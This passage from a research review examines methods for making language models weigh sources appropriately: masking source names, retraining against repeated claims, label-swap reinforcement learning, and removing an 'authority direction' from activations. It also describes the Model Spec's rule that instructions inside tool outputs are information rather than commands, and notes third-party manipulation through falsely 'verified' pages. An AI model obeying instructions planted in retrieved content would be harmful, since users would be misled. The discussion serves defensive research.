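A developer can also remove names and web addresses before the model sees the documents. In Song and colleagues' tests, this weakened source preferences but didn't eliminate them.

The more a source's name indicates about its reliability, the more accuracy a model loses when the name is hidden. In the example of the two listings sites with different track records, a model that can't see which site is which can only guess, so its accuracy drops from 80% to 50%. Yao and colleagues' tests also suggest that knowing the source helps, since models answered more questions correctly when they first picked out the most authoritative site by its web address.

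Hiding the names can also make ten pages from one publisher look like ten independent reports, and it makes a model less likely to notice that a page comes from a partisan site or an impostor. Hiding them is most useful when the model can assess everything that matters from the content, as with an argument it can check in full or two products whose listings cover all the requirements.

A compromise is to hide the source for only part of the task. Su and colleagues suggest keeping trust labels out of the step that produces the verdict and using them only to set confidence and decide whether to search further. A user might then learn that a page clearly lists the museum's closing time as six but comes from an unreliable site. They leave testing this design to future work.

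### Retraining the model

Training can change a model's behavior without extra instructions in each prompt. Song and colleagues almost removed a preference for Amazon by training on balanced examples. Schuster and colleagues used training more narrowly, to stop repeated claims from swaying a model.

They kept an unchanged copy of Gemma-3-4B as a teacher and trained a second copy to give the same answers as the teacher had given without repetition. The training minimised this quantity:

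loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term preserves the model's original source preferences, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table of facts appears twice.

The researchers trained the student on claims from newspapers and individuals, then tested it on claims from governments and social media. They also prompted it to consider the sources' credibility. The table shows averages over seven training runs, in percentage points. The preference columns show how strongly the model favoured the government's claim when neither claim appeared twice.

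| Government claim against | Effect of repetition, before | Effect of repetition, after | Preference for government, before | Preference for government, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim with no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Social media claim | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The largest reduction in the effect of repetition was 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its preference for the government over an unsourced claim. But its preference for the government over social media grew from 3.4 points to 9.1. These results come from one small model, and because they combine training with a prompt, they don't show what the training would achieve alone.

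The method could also make a model discount real agreement. The training penalises any change caused by a second copy of a table, even though two matching reports may come from people who checked separately. After training, the model treated two social media accounts that each posted a table more like two accounts named above a single table. That is right if one account copied the other, but not if they are independent. Deleting duplicates instead would have worked in this experiment, but Schuster and colleagues point out that duplicates are harder to identify in real search results and that deleting them without regard to source could discard something useful.

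Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model's good answers. They first trained models on fact-checking without any reward for using or ignoring the trust labels. In a model with eight billion parameters, the share of confident verdicts that changed after a label swap rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. This may be partly because the correct verdict was "refutes" for every training claim with a low-trust source, so the label helped to predict the answer.

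One remedy was to train the model on each labelled claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the high and low labels swapped, and reward it for giving the same verdict both times. In the four-billion-parameter model, this reduced verdict changes caused by the labels from 8.9% to 7.8% in the main test, and clearly reduced them in four of six settings. Accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 61.7% after ordinary training. The model still lowered its confidence and asked for more evidence when its sources lost their good ratings, so it hadn't just learned to ignore the labels.

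But the benefit was small. The training didn't reduce reversals between "supports" and "refutes", and it had no detectable effect on the larger model. Su and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have needed longer training, because it learned at a quarter of the speed over the same number of steps.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trains models to grade how well a search agent uses its sources, including whether it accounts for their independence and resolves conflicts between them. When an answering model was trained with these grades as its only reward, its average score from a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19. It received the same documents as before, so the gain came from how it used them. A higher grade means better handling of sources, which should help accuracy but doesn't guarantee it.

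### Removing the signal of authority

Researchers can also alter a model's activations while it answers. Kumar and Chopra removed an "authority direction", a pattern they found by comparing activations with and without a source's endorsement. The table shows how often five models gave the endorsed wrong answer before and after the removal. The practical questions ask how to do everyday physical tasks.

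| Model | Trivia, before | Trivia, after | Practical questions, before | Practical questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.7% | 5.2% | 57.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59.9% | 44.0% | 87.6% | 73.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 83.4% | 64.0% | 96.2% | 78.0% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% | 53.3% | 89.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 58.7% | 55.8% | 97.7% | 97.1% |

The method nearly eliminated misplaced deference in Qwen3.5, reduced it somewhat in three other models and barely affected it in Gemma-4. Kumar and Chopra found the direction using trivia, so its effect on the practical questions shows it isn't specific to one set of questions. But they chose the layer and strength that worked best, so the reductions may be somewhat smaller in new tests.

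The models showed no detectable loss of other abilities on 300 general questions and 200 school mathematics problems. But these tests were too small to rule out losses of roughly 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

The more important drawback is still unknown, because the altered models weren't tested on whether they could still benefit from a correct source. They may benefit less, because the authority direction averages the changes produced by right and wrong endorsements, so it probably reflects the endorsement itself and not whether the endorsement is mistaken. If removing the direction makes a model 20 percentage points less likely to accept either kind of endorsement, the model's accuracy will fall with any source that is right more than half the time.

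Mammen and colleagues leave the same question open. When a physician had endorsed a wrong answer to a medical question, subtracting an authority direction from the models moved their accuracy back towards its usual level. But physicians are often right. Going by the gains and losses in the original tests, advice from physicians who were right 90% of the time would raise the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B by about 31 points overall. Removing the physicians' influence completely would protect the model from a few wrong endorsements but lose the whole gain.

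This kind of intervention also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the company that runs a closed model could use it, but its customers usually couldn't.

### What developers ask of their models

Model developers can also state how they want models to treat outside material. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The core of the Model Spec is a "chain of command", which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict.

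The first version of the Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models to assume that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and to treat any instructions inside them as "information rather than instructions to follow". This guards against hidden instructions, but it doesn't cover whether an assistant should believe factual claims in that material, such as a closing time on a page.

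OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi writes that the chain of command is fundamentally unchanged, but the new version lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk. That could cover a page falsely labeled as verified, though probably not one whose author made an honest mistake.

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should be transparent about what they know and don't know. An assistant following this principle would tell the user that a web page contradicted the closing time it remembered, instead of silently changing its answer. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a similar example from the guidelines, in which a model comparing job offers may use priorities the user mentioned earlier if it makes its assumptions visible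 and lets the user correct them. Applied to sources, this would mean telling the user when an answer relies on a page that claims to be verified without explaining how.

thezvi contrasts Anthropic's written constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue, with OpenAI's rules. Under either approach, a model still has to learn how much to trust a particular source. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the revised Model Spec, and CNA reports that the company is exploring new training methods to help models internalise the spec's principles.
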